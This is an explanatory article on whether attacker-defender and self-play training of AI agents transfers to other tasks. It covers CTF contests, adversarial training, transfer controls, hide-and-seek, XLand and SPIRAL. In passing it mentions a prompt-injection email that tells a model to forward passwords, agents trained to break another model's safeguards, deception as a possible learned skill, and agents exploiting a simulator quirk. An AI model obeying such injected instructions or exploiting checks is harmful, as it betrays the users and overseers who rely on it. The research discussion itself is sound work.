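# Do attacker-defender competitions between AI agents produce skills that transfer to other tasks?

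## What attacker-defender training is and how transfer is measured

In an attacker-defender competition, one AI agent earns reward for breaking something, such as a computer network or another model's safeguards, and another earns reward for protecting it. Developers use these contests both to train agents and to test finished ones. The training might improve not only agents' security skills but also their planning, use of software tools, general reasoning or ability to deceive. Psychologists call this carry-over from one task to another "transfer", and they have argued for more than a century about how far it reaches.

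### How the training works

The agents are mostly large language models, which write text piece by piece according to billions of internal numbers called weights. A model gets its first weights from training on huge amounts of text. All later training is called post-training, and this is when models compete. Post-training usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a model writes eight solutions to an algebra problem, a program checks the final answers, and the algorithm makes the correct solutions more likely. Researchers call rewards "verifiable" when a program can check the outcome, as it can in mathematics and in much of computer security.

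In self-play, a model trains against an opponent that is also learning, usually a copy of itself, instead of being graded against an answer key. One copy might guard a server while the other tries to get in. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way on simple zero-sum games, and *Stratagem* (2026) describes SPIRAL's training loop in four steps. The system picks a game, two copies of the current model play it to the end, the game engine scores each player (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and an algorithm updates the model's weights. Because both players are the same model, the opponent improves whenever the model does.

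Capture the flag (CTF) is a type of security contest in which players prove a break-in by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. In a "Jeopardy-style" CTF, each challenge is a separate, fixed puzzle, such as decrypting a message to recover the flag inside it. In an attack-defence CTF, each side runs the same flawed services and must patch its own while breaking into the other's. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran such matches between AI agents in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025). Agents earned 100 points for a flag from an ordinary user account, 200 for a flag from the administrator's account, and 13 per round for a working service, and they lost points when services failed. An agent that attacks well but lets its own server crash can therefore lose.

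Training on fixed puzzles, which have no defender, is ordinary reinforcement learning with a checkable answer, so gains from it provide little evidence about the effects of competition itself.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks designed to defeat it, so that it learns to resist them. For example, a model that handles a user's email might be trained on messages with hidden instructions to forward passwords, and rewarded for ignoring them. The attacks can come from a fixed list, with no opponent that learns. When a second model invents them instead and improves as the defender does, the set-up is close to self-play.

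### Changed weights, better harnesses and plain tests

People use "learned from competition" to describe three different things. In some cases, an algorithm has changed the model's weights, which is the only way the model itself can gain a new skill. In others, engineers have improved the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In the rest, finished systems were scored in a match, and neither the weights nor the harness changed.

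*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports cases that show the difference between adding software around a model and training the model itself. (Penetration testing is authorised hacking to find weaknesses.) OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 39 tasks on one CTF benchmark, and 73 after researchers gave it a way to look up relevant documents and a better interface to the target machine. The model itself did not change, so the gain would disappear without the extra software. Another team trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 6,188 written solutions to past contests, and its score rose by 13.1 percentage points across three benchmarks. This training did change the model's weights, but it used other people's solutions and involved no opponent.

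Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran 20-minute matches that tested agents but did not train any models. In some matches, each contestant used its own model and its own harness, so a difference in points cannot be attributed to either one.

Some cases are borderline. During a match, a model can read the record of its failed attempts and try something else. This looks like learning, but the effect lasts only while the record is in the model's working memory, unless the harness saves notes. Developers can also train a model on the match transcripts later, in which case the match contributes to new skill through that training.

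### A ladder of transfer

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as the spread of a skill between closely related fields, as when studying algebra helps with geometry. Far transfer is the spread of a skill between loosely related fields, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. For security agents, a scale with several steps between near and far transfer is more useful. The examples below assume an agent that trained by attacking and defending one small network.

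| Rung | Example of a test |
| --- | --- |
| New opponent | The same network, with a defender the agent has never met |
| New network | Different machines with different flaws |
| New security task | Finding a vulnerability by reading source code |
| Other computer work | Repairing an ordinary fault in a program |
| Reasoning or social behaviour outside computing | A mathematics contest, a negotiation, a chance to mislead a user |

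The top two rows are near transfer, the bottom two are far transfer, and a new security task falls in between. Success in one row is only weak evidence of success in the next. For example, an agent that beats every new defender on the network it trained on may do so because it knows that network very well.

Research on people gives some reason to expect little far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones trained. Gobet and Sala pooled studies of memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games, and found an average far-transfer effect of 0.12 standard deviations. When they kept only studies whose comparison group also did some activity, and corrected for publication bias, the effect was 0.00. Near transfer, to similar tasks, remained after the placebo controls. The zero may not apply to language models at all, but a study of AI training with a weak comparison could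 overstate transfer in the same way.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence on language models, though not from attacker-defender contests. It compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Because those models differed in many ways, the study also trained three copies of one small model under identical settings, one each on mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy questions. Skills in mathematics and code transferred to each other, but not to fields like law and medicine. This fits the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth's old theory that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. If the theory holds for security agents, their training should help more readily with other computer work than with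 negotiation.

### Elicitation and new ability

A model may score higher after training because it can do something new, or because it has started to use an ability it already had. Researchers call the second case elicitation. It can be surprisingly easy to achieve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for one Qwen model, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

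The usual way to tell the two apart is to give both the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a trained model may do better on its first try yet solve no more problems than the original over a large number of tries. In that case, training has only made good answers more frequent. If the trained model solves problems that the original never solved in the same number of tries, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve.

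Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, applied this test to each of 300 questions. They call a question "realized" if the model answers it correctly in normal use, and "reachable" if at least one of 200 sampled answers is correct. In the most striking case, a reinforcement-learning method called DAPO raised the realized share by 14.7 points while the reachable share fell by 13.3, making the model more reliable but narrower. In all four of their cleanest comparisons, every newly answered question had been reachable before training. But methods that also had the model imitate worked solutions did raise the reachable share, so not every kind of post-training is limited to questions the model could already reach.

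*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning does create new abilities by improving small sub-skills until the model can chain them into solutions it could not produce before. Some arithmetic shows why the two camps can look at similar data and disagree. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The whole chain then works about once in 1,000 attempts, so 200 attempts would most likely all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the chain works about one time in three. A test with 200 attempts would probably count this as a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Hacking a network takes a long chain of steps, so the argument matters more for security agents than for models that answer short questions.

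The length of training also affects what a model learns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that short runs mostly taught the model how to lay out its answers. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent under a lenient scoring rule that ignores layout. A skill elicited from the original model can be misused as easily as a new one. The distinction matters more for forecasting, because elicitation stops producing gains once the original model has no unused skills left.

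### The controls a transfer claim needs

Comparing a trained model with the same model before training is necessary, but it favors the trained model, which has had practice at taking tests. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied versions of a Qwen mathematics model that other teams had trained to reason. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Wang and Heckel then gave every model, including the original, practice on the benchmark, using one solved example followed by reinforcement learning that treated the model's own most common answer as correct. The gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation) kept its lead.

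So a study also needs a model that gets equal training without an opponent: the same starting weights, the same amount of computation and, as far as possible, the same tasks. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, show what this looks like with children. Some classes had 25 hours of chess lessons, others had 25 hours of checkers, and the rest had only normal school. The three groups did not differ significantly in mathematics afterwards. The checkers group was there to absorb whatever comes from novelty and an enthusiastic instructor, which a comparison with normal school alone would have credited to chess. (Classes in this experiment were not assigned at random. A smaller one with random assignment did not favour chess either.)

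A third comparison model should train on answer format alone, earning reward for writing its answer in the expected place whether or not the answer is right. This comparison is needed because format training alone can raise scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of about 11 points from such a reward, less than the gain from rewarding correct answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that format training accounted for about 85 percent of the improvement in the first 15 training steps and then stalled.

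In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much answer format can distort claims of transfer. Many grading programs look for the answer inside a marked box. Lyu gave general-knowledge and science questions to four models trained mainly on mathematics, then graded the same outputs again with a program that also reads answers in plain text. The regrading reduced the average gain from training from 22.5 points to 4.0. On one larger model, trained by another method, format explained only about 2 percent of the gain, so the effect has to be measured each time. Format can also produce false losses. A grader that looked for a line beginning "Answer:" gave the trained models zero in most comparisons because they had put their answers in the box. Some of the decline that Hu and colleagues saw outside the trained fields could have a similar cause.

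Security benchmarks have this problem too. He et al. warn that an agent trained on write-ups of past contests may do better on a test drawn from overlapping contests because it is familiar with the format. They also describe a comparison of archived and live contests that found 71 cases of agents recalling a flag from their training data. The tasks in a transfer test therefore have to be held out, meaning kept out of training entirely.

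A narrower comparison tests whether it matters that the opponent learns. One model trains against an opponent that improves alongside it, and another trains against a fixed one. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for their games. If both models end up equally good, having an opponent may still help, but self-play has added nothing.

Finally, the result should hold in more than one model family. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse with the same training, so a study that used only Qwen might have concluded that random rewards teach mathematics. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but some suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given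 the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, compared with about 4 percent for a Llama model.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model scores 40 percent on a held-out planning test before training in attacker-defender contests and 50 percent afterward. A copy given the same amount of training without an opponent scores 47 percent, and a copy trained only on answer format scores 44 percent.

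Of the 10-point gain, 3 points come from competition, the difference between 50 and 47. Another 4 come from learning the format and 3 from ordinary practice, assuming that both fully trained models learned the format. The 3 points for competition already exclude the format gain, because the model with equal training has it too. If another copy had trained against a fixed opponent and scored 49, then 2 of those 3 points would come from having an adversary at all and 1 from the adversary's improvement.

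Even those 3 points may be noise. On a test of 500 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone. A 3-point gap would need roughly 2,100 questions to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, or fewer if the analysis compares the models question by question. Training is also partly random, so the whole experiment needs several runs. If the gap turns out to be real, the many-attempts test is still needed to determine whether competition taught the model to plan or only got it to plan more often.

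## Theory and early simulations: why competition might build general skill

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so their scores always add up to zero. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A break-in contest is zero-sum if the attacker gets +1 and the defender −1 when a file is stolen, and the reverse when it stays safe. The attack-defence CTFs that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran are only roughly zero-sum, because both sides also earn points for keeping their services running.

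Much of the theory about what agents learn from such games dates from 2017 to 2021, when researchers were training agents on board games, video games and simulated bodies. Most of those agents started with random weights and no prior knowledge, which matters a lot when applying the results to language models.

### An opponent as a source of new problems

A player alone on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones, does best by lining the edge of the board. Once the player finds this solution, there is nothing left to learn. With a second player using white stones, the task becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that an agent practising alone can get only as clever as its environment requires. Someone then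 has to keep building harder environments for it, which is slow.

An opponent that learns can create new challenges without anyone having to design them. Suppose a defender finds a way to block the attacker's usual route into a network. The attacker now gets less reward for its old behaviour, so training pushes it towards something else. When it finds another route, the defender has a new problem to solve. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence of challenges, which learners create for each other, an autocurriculum. They compare this to evolution, citing a theory that human intelligence grew because people had to outmanoeuvre increasingly clever rivals in their own social group.

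The problems also tend to be at the right difficulty. The Elo system used in chess, a common model of game results, gives a player's probability of winning as P = 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where d is the player's skill minus the opponent's and α is a constant. A small improvement in skill therefore raises P at a rate of αP(1 − P). For evenly matched players this rate is 0.25α. For a player who already wins 99 percent of games it is about 0.01α, or 25 times less, which gives the training algorithm almost no signal to learn from. The same is true for a player who nearly always loses. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) use this model in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* to explain that self-play works well in games like chess and Go because the difference in skill stays near zero however strong the players get.

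In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tried the idea on simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies that played simple physical games, such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. A win earned 1,000 points, and a loss subtracted 1,000. Although no part of the reward was for ducking or feinting, humanoids learned to duck under a blocker's raised arms, and penalty takers learned to feint left and right before shooting.

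The agents needed help to start learning, though, because a humanoid that moves at random falls over and almost never wins by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore initially rewarded basic skills such as standing and walking, and phased this reward out over roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training. Agents that kept the reward throughout did worse against agents whose reward shifted to winning alone. In sumo, for instance, those that kept it only learned to stand up and move towards the middle of the ring.

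The study also included a small transfer test. The researchers put a sumo-trained humanoid in a simulated wind, with no opponent, and counted the steps before it fell. In the weakest wind it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind the figures were 123 and 95. The skill did transfer, but this is near transfer, since sumo training also involves being pushed. The walker is also a weak comparison, because only a humanoid trained to withstand random pushes, with no opponent, would have shown whether competition added anything.

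### Ladders and cycles

The autocurriculum argument rests on the assumption that an agent which beats its predecessor is better in general. Balduzzi and colleagues show when this assumption fails. They describe a game as a function φ(v, w), the payoff to agent v when it plays agent w, and prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating f, and the payoff is f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, each agent's wins over some opponents exactly cancel its losses to others.

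Rock-paper-scissors is all cycle. The table gives the payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose self-play in rock-paper-scissors starts with an agent that always plays rock, and each new agent is trained to beat the previous one. The second agent plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new agent beats the last, so a researcher watching only those matches would see constant success, even though every agent's average payoff against the three strategies is zero.

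Most games have both parts, and the cycle can hide how little the agents are improving. Suppose each generation gains 0.1 points of real skill but also moves one step around the rock-paper-scissors cycle, where a win or loss counts for a full point. Generation 12 beats generation 11 by 1.1 points, loses to generation 10 by 0.8, and beats generation 1 by only 0.1. Real skill rises with every generation, but it accounts for only 0.1 of the 1.1-point win over the latest opponent.

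Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that real games can contain enormous cycles of strategies. Their proof relies on players using their early moves as signals while either side can still win. Two players could each signal a number, look up the pair in a table agreed in advance, and play out the result it gives. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. This allows a cycle of 47 strategies in noughts and crosses, and one of at least 2^1000 in Go.

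Nobody trying to win would play like that, and the authors expect these strategies to be of middling strength at best. They suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards expert play, where skill decides most matches. They found this shape in all nine games they examined, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in records of real games from two online chess servers.

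Security contests may be more cyclic than chess. An exploit can work against every defender that lacks a particular patch and fail against the rest, regardless of either side's general skill. This is a guess based on how exploits work, and these studies did not measure it.

The rating f measures strength in only one game, so an agent can climb the ladder a long way without improving at anything else. A program that has taught itself to play superhuman Go still can't play draughts. An absence of cycles therefore helps progress within the game, but it does not by itself predict transfer.

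### Why a pool of opponents helps

The usual remedy for cycling is to train against many opponents, including old ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that faces only paper will switch to scissors. An agent that faces an equal mix of rock and paper averages +0.5 with paper, 0 with scissors and −0.5 with rock, so it stays with paper. If every new strategy joins the pool, paper becomes more common until scissors is the better reply, and later rock. Over many rounds the pool approaches equal shares of all three. An agent that plays this mix breaks even on average against any opponent.

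In a game that has levels of skill as well as cycles like rock-paper-scissors, training against a pool of opponents can force real improvement. Paper can beat a pool of only rock without any gain in skill, but a strategy that beats rock, paper and scissors has to come from outside the cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this for a simplified game made of separate layers of skill: training converges if each new strategy beats the whole pool and the pool is at least as large as the lowest layer its members occupy. The pool may not have to be very big. In the chess records, groups of strategies of similar strength were never much larger than 50, so about 50 opponents gave good coverage.

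Bansal and colleagues tested how the choice of training opponent affects skill at sumo. They trained some agents against only the latest version of the opponent and others against versions drawn at random from some part of its history, then had the agents play each other. Humanoids trained against the latest version won 25 percent of these matches, while those trained on the more recent half of the history won 63 percent. Those trained on the full history won 35 percent, probably because the earliest humanoids could not stand up, so there was nothing to learn from them. Four-legged agents are decent opponents even when they move at random, and those trained on the full history did best, winning 50 percent of their matches, compared with 34 percent for those trained against the latest version.

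Another problem was that agents trained for a long time against one opponent became good at beating it but did poorly against others that had learned the same game from a different random start. Training three agents together as a pool made the humanoids clearly stronger but made little difference to the four-legged agents.

Training against a pool of opponents can also produce narrow skills. Balduzzi and colleagues designed a method that trains each good agent against the opponents it already beats or ties, so that it develops its strengths. In two games about dividing up limited resources, the method beat ordinary self-play and two simpler pool methods. But they warn that if every agent has a different weakness, the method will produce many specialists, each with a trick that works on one opponent. For a security agent, this would mean many exploits but little general skill at finding them.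 Opponent diversity comes up again with GPT-Red, in the section on prompt injection and jailbreaks.

### Hide-and-seek and its transfer tests

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is probably the best-known example of an autocurriculum, and unlike most early studies, it tested transfer properly. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, hiders scored +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could lock objects in place so that only their own team could unlock them, but they got no reward for touching any object.

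Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | When it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes | After about 25 million games |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 75 million games later |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 10 million games later |
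| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the fort | After about 380 million games in total |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Agents could ride a box only because a quirk in the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on something they were holding. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

The number of stages depended on the environment as well as on competition. All six appeared when walls, starting positions and numbers of objects varied at random. At most four appeared without walls, and two when everything was fixed. The opponent could create interesting problems only because the world contained enough things to use. Baker and colleagues also thought this world was unlikely to produce anything beyond the sixth stage.

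To test whether the agents had learned anything reusable, the researchers gave them five new tasks with the same body, senses and types of objects. They reset the final layer of each network, then trained the network further on each task. One comparison agent started from random weights. Another had practised without opponents, earning reward for reaching situations it had rarely seen.

| Task | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
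| --- | --- |
| Lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison agents |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Watch boxes disappear behind a wall and count how many went each way | Slightly worse than the agent that had explored without opponents |
| Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as starting from random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

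Training on hide-and-seek therefore helped on three of the five tasks, and the gains were small. The shelter result is the most surprising, because the hiders had spent most of their training building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents carried over useful ways of perceiving the scene but not their skills, which were too closely tied to the original game for further training to separate.

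The researchers also repeated the tests with agents saved at each of the six stages. On the lock-and-return task, scores rose with every stage, and the final agent did 20 percent better than the first-stage one, which fits the idea that competition was building memory and navigation. On the two building tasks, first-stage agents, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones. At counting, first-stage agents did far better than any of the comparison agents, but later-stage agents lost the ability, so an agent can evidently keep improving at a contest while getting worse at another skill it learned earlier.

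All of these tests took place in the same simulated world as the training, so they measure fairly near transfer. The small gains are still informative, because an agent that can barely reuse its fort-building skill to build a shelter seems unlikely to reuse it for a less similar task.

### XLand and unseen games

DeepMind's XLand project instead varied the games themselves. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and the rules of games to play in them. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while out of the opponent's sight. Depending on the players' goals, a game can be competitive, cooperative or a mixture. Each agent can see its own goal but not the others'.

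The final agent trained on about 700,000 different games. A program picked tasks that suited its current level, discarding any that it had already mastered, that it could not yet do, or that an agent acting at random could do. The system trained several agents at once and copied the more successful ones. It did this for five generations. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent and also played against it.

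The researchers then tested the agent without further training ("zero-shot") on games and worlds held out of training. It scored at least some reward in 95 percent of the test tasks, including every task in which people could. Its median score was 112 percent of a benchmark based on the best mix of previously trained agents, and it reached at least 82 percent of that benchmark in 90 percent of cases. It also played reasonable versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag (the playground game with cubes for flags, not the hacking contest), which it had not encountered before. On new tasks, about 30 minutes of extra training often raised its score a lot, whereas agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

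This is much stronger transfer than in hide-and-seek, and the variety of games seems to be the main reason. An agent facing hundreds of thousands of games can't tie everything it knows to one of them, so it has to read the goal and work out what to do. When Stooke and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, they found that choosing suitable tasks was especially important. They did not train a version on cooperative or solo games alone, so their results don't separate the effect of competition from the effect of variety. Competition may have contributed, since the program picked stronger opponents and more competitive games as the agents improved, although no one had programmed it to do so. In the first two generations, agents also earned reward for repeatedly achieving a goal and then undoing it, which Stooke and colleagues compare to playing against oneself.

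Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, combines both sources of difficulty, opponents and levels, in a method called MAESTRO. It keeps a pool of past opponents and, for each one, a set of levels on which the learner does much worse than it could. It pairs levels with opponents because a level may be hard against one opponent and easy against another. As training went on, the laser-tag levels gained more walls and the car-racing tracks gained sharper bends.

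XLand's tests all used the same kind of world, controls and simulated physics. The agent could play new games in that world, but the study provides no evidence that it could do an unrelated task, such as repairing a computer program.

### Network attacks, from nothing and from a pretrained model

A computer security experiment showed that a trained attacker can fail after a change only to the network's IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers). Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, used NetSecGame, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to find a server, break into it and send its data to a machine outside. They made six copies of the network that differed only in their IP addresses. They trained the agents that needed it on five copies and tested every agent on the sixth. No defender was active,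 so the experiment tested how attack skills transfer without testing the effect of competition.

A person would hardly notice the change, because the machines, their flaws and the route to the data were all the same. Several of the agents did worse than an agent that picked actions at random.

| Agent | How it works | Wins on the new addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Picks any valid action | 6% |
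| DQN, two versions | Learn from scratch how valuable each action is | 2–3% |
| DDQN | Does the same, but reads the situation through a pretrained text encoder | 0% |
| Reptile | Trained to adapt quickly, then practises on the new network | 3% |
| MAML | Uses another method of learning to adapt, then practises on the new network | 40% |
| LLM-BERT | A language model analyses the situation and smaller trained models choose the action | 52% |
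| Conceptual | Learns from scratch, with fixed rules that replace addresses by descriptions | 66% |
| ReAct | A language model with instructions and no training in the game | 95% |

The two DQN agents had won 25 and 35 percent of games when they trained and tested on the same network, so they had learned something there. The DDQN agent is harder to judge because Ondřej and colleagues report that it won every game on the training networks, but elsewhere in the paper they put its win rate on a familiar network at zero. Its text encoder may explain why it failed on the new network. When they gave the encoder the same situations with different addresses, it placed them in separate clusters, as if they had little in common.

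The conceptual agent's rules avoid this by turning an address into something like "a host with port 22 open", so the agent never sees the numbers that change. This worked fairly well, but people had to write the rules, and the agent still needed 331,000 training games. ReAct, a prompting method in which a language model reasons about the situation before choosing each action, needed no training games. Using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, it won 250 of 263 games, and 12 of its 13 losses came from getting stuck on invalid actions.

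The comparison is uneven, so it does not show that one learning algorithm is better than another. The language model is vastly larger than the other agents and costs far more to run, MAML and Reptile got extra practice on the new network, and there was only one new set of addresses. Pretraining does not guarantee success, since the DDQN agent had a pretrained encoder and never won. Using a language model to do the reasoning seems to have helped, because its training text covered enough about networks for it to treat an address as a label.

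The wrestlers and hiders in the older simulations had to learn everything from scratch, including balance and the use of a box, and their skills stayed specific to the world where they learned them. A pretrained language model starts with general concepts and can sometimes win from the beginning, so it may not need a starter reward or hundreds of millions of games. If training improves how it uses those concepts, the improvement is more likely to carry over to other tasks, which is a reason to expect more transfer than Baker and colleagues found. The argument about cycles still applies, because it depends on the game and not on how the players acquired their skills.

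Pretraining also makes transfer harder to measure. Suppose a lab trained gpt-oss-120b in attacker-defender matches on the five familiar networks, and it then won 96 percent of games on the sixth. That would be impressive for an agent that started from nothing, but it would be almost no evidence of transfer for this model, which won 95 percent without the matches. A useful test has to be hard enough that the model often fails it before the matches.

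## Language models trained by playing zero-sum games

Liu and colleagues built SPIRAL to find out whether competition makes a pretrained model better at other tasks. They trained small language models on three simple games, then tested them on mathematics and science questions. The main model had got most of these questions wrong before training. None of the games involves hacking, so the study tests far transfer from zero-sum games in general.

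Scores rose a lot, but later experiments with better comparisons suggest that most of the improvement came from practice at reasoning, and that playing against an opponent added a few points at most.

### How SPIRAL trains a model

The three games are noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and can check, bet, call or fold, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade five resources, such as wood and gold, which are worth different amounts to each player. The player whose holdings gain more value wins.

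SPIRAL has the same model play both sides of each game and scores it only at the end. At each turn, the model reads a prompt containing its role and the game so far, then writes out its reasoning followed by a move. Training then makes all of the winner's text, including the reasoning, more likely and the loser's text less likely.

The two seats are not equally good, though. Whoever moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average of results, b, for each game and seat, and updates it after every game:

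b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here R is the result for that seat, and α is 0.95, so each new game counts for 5 percent of the average. The advantage, A, determines how strongly the algorithm adjusts the weights and in which direction. Suppose the average for the first player is 0.40. A win moves it to 0.43 and gives an advantage of 0.57, while a loss moves it to 0.33 and gives −1.33, so an unexpected loss changes the weights more than an expected win does.

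Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its moves, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent about 150 steps into training.

### What improved

The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Models with "Base" in their names have had no post-training.

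| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for the smallest model held when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. Imitation still did worse after they doubled the number of expert games.

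The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, but the two models that already had post-training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Another post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gained about 1 point based on the average of its eight scores, though the averages printed in the paper don't match those scores and put the gain nearer 2. A base model has never practised answering questions in a set format, so almost any training might help it.

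The game records suggest it had a lot of this kind of learning to do. At the start of training, games lasted 1.7 moves on average. Noughts and crosses takes at least five moves to win, so many games presumably ended because a player made an invalid move. By step 128, the average was 7.6 moves.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised the smallest model's average to 46.0, slightly more than self-play did. Self-play came surprisingly close even though it included no mathematics, possibly because both kinds of training bring out much the same ability. Self-play after the mathematics training raised the average to 48.1, which suggests that the two don't overlap completely. But Liu and colleagues did not try giving the mathematics model the same amount of extra mathematics training instead, so the 2-point gain could simply come from training for longer.

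Transfer to similar games was strong. On versions with a larger board, more cards or more resources, the self-play model won 36.1 percent of games on average, compared with 18.4 percent for the imitator and 11.0 percent for the base model. But on a set of six games, three of them new, it won 59.5 percent against a fixed Gemini model, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model won nearly as many, 57.6 percent, without training on these games.

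### Did the games teach ways of reasoning?

Liu and colleagues think that the model learned general ways of reasoning from the games and then used them in mathematics. In Kuhn poker, for instance, the jack is the lowest card, so a player holding it loses whenever the cards are shown. If the opponent bets, the player should fold, because calling loses two chips and folding loses only one. To work this out, the model has to list the cases and compare their expected values, which is also useful in many mathematics problems.

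The researchers used GPT-4.1 to identify these habits in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions from different stages of training. By the end, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems call for them. Both habits became more common during training, while mathematics scores rose from 31.2 to 39.6.

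This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Training on mathematics might also have made case analysis more common, and the researchers did not run the same classification on the comparison models. The classifier also looked for the form of the reasoning, which can improve while the answer stays wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to round three cosmic ages to the nearest power of ten. The fully trained model sets out three neat cases, and the paper marks all of them as correct, but two of the answers, 20 minutes and 400,000 years, are not powers of ten.

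### Opponents that do not learn

A more direct test is to keep the game and replace the learning opponent with a fixed one. Liu and colleagues did this with Kuhn poker:

| Training opponent | Average on the eight benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3, fixed | 29.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, fixed | 33.4 |
| A copy of itself, learning | 43.4 |

The paper's strongest evidence that a learning opponent matters comes from the model trained against Gemini. It went from no wins at step 16 to a 62.5 percent win rate at step 384, but its reasoning scores didn't improve. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned to exploit one opponent's habits. It played the same game for the same kind of reward as the self-play model, so neither the game nor the reward was enough by itself to raise the scores.

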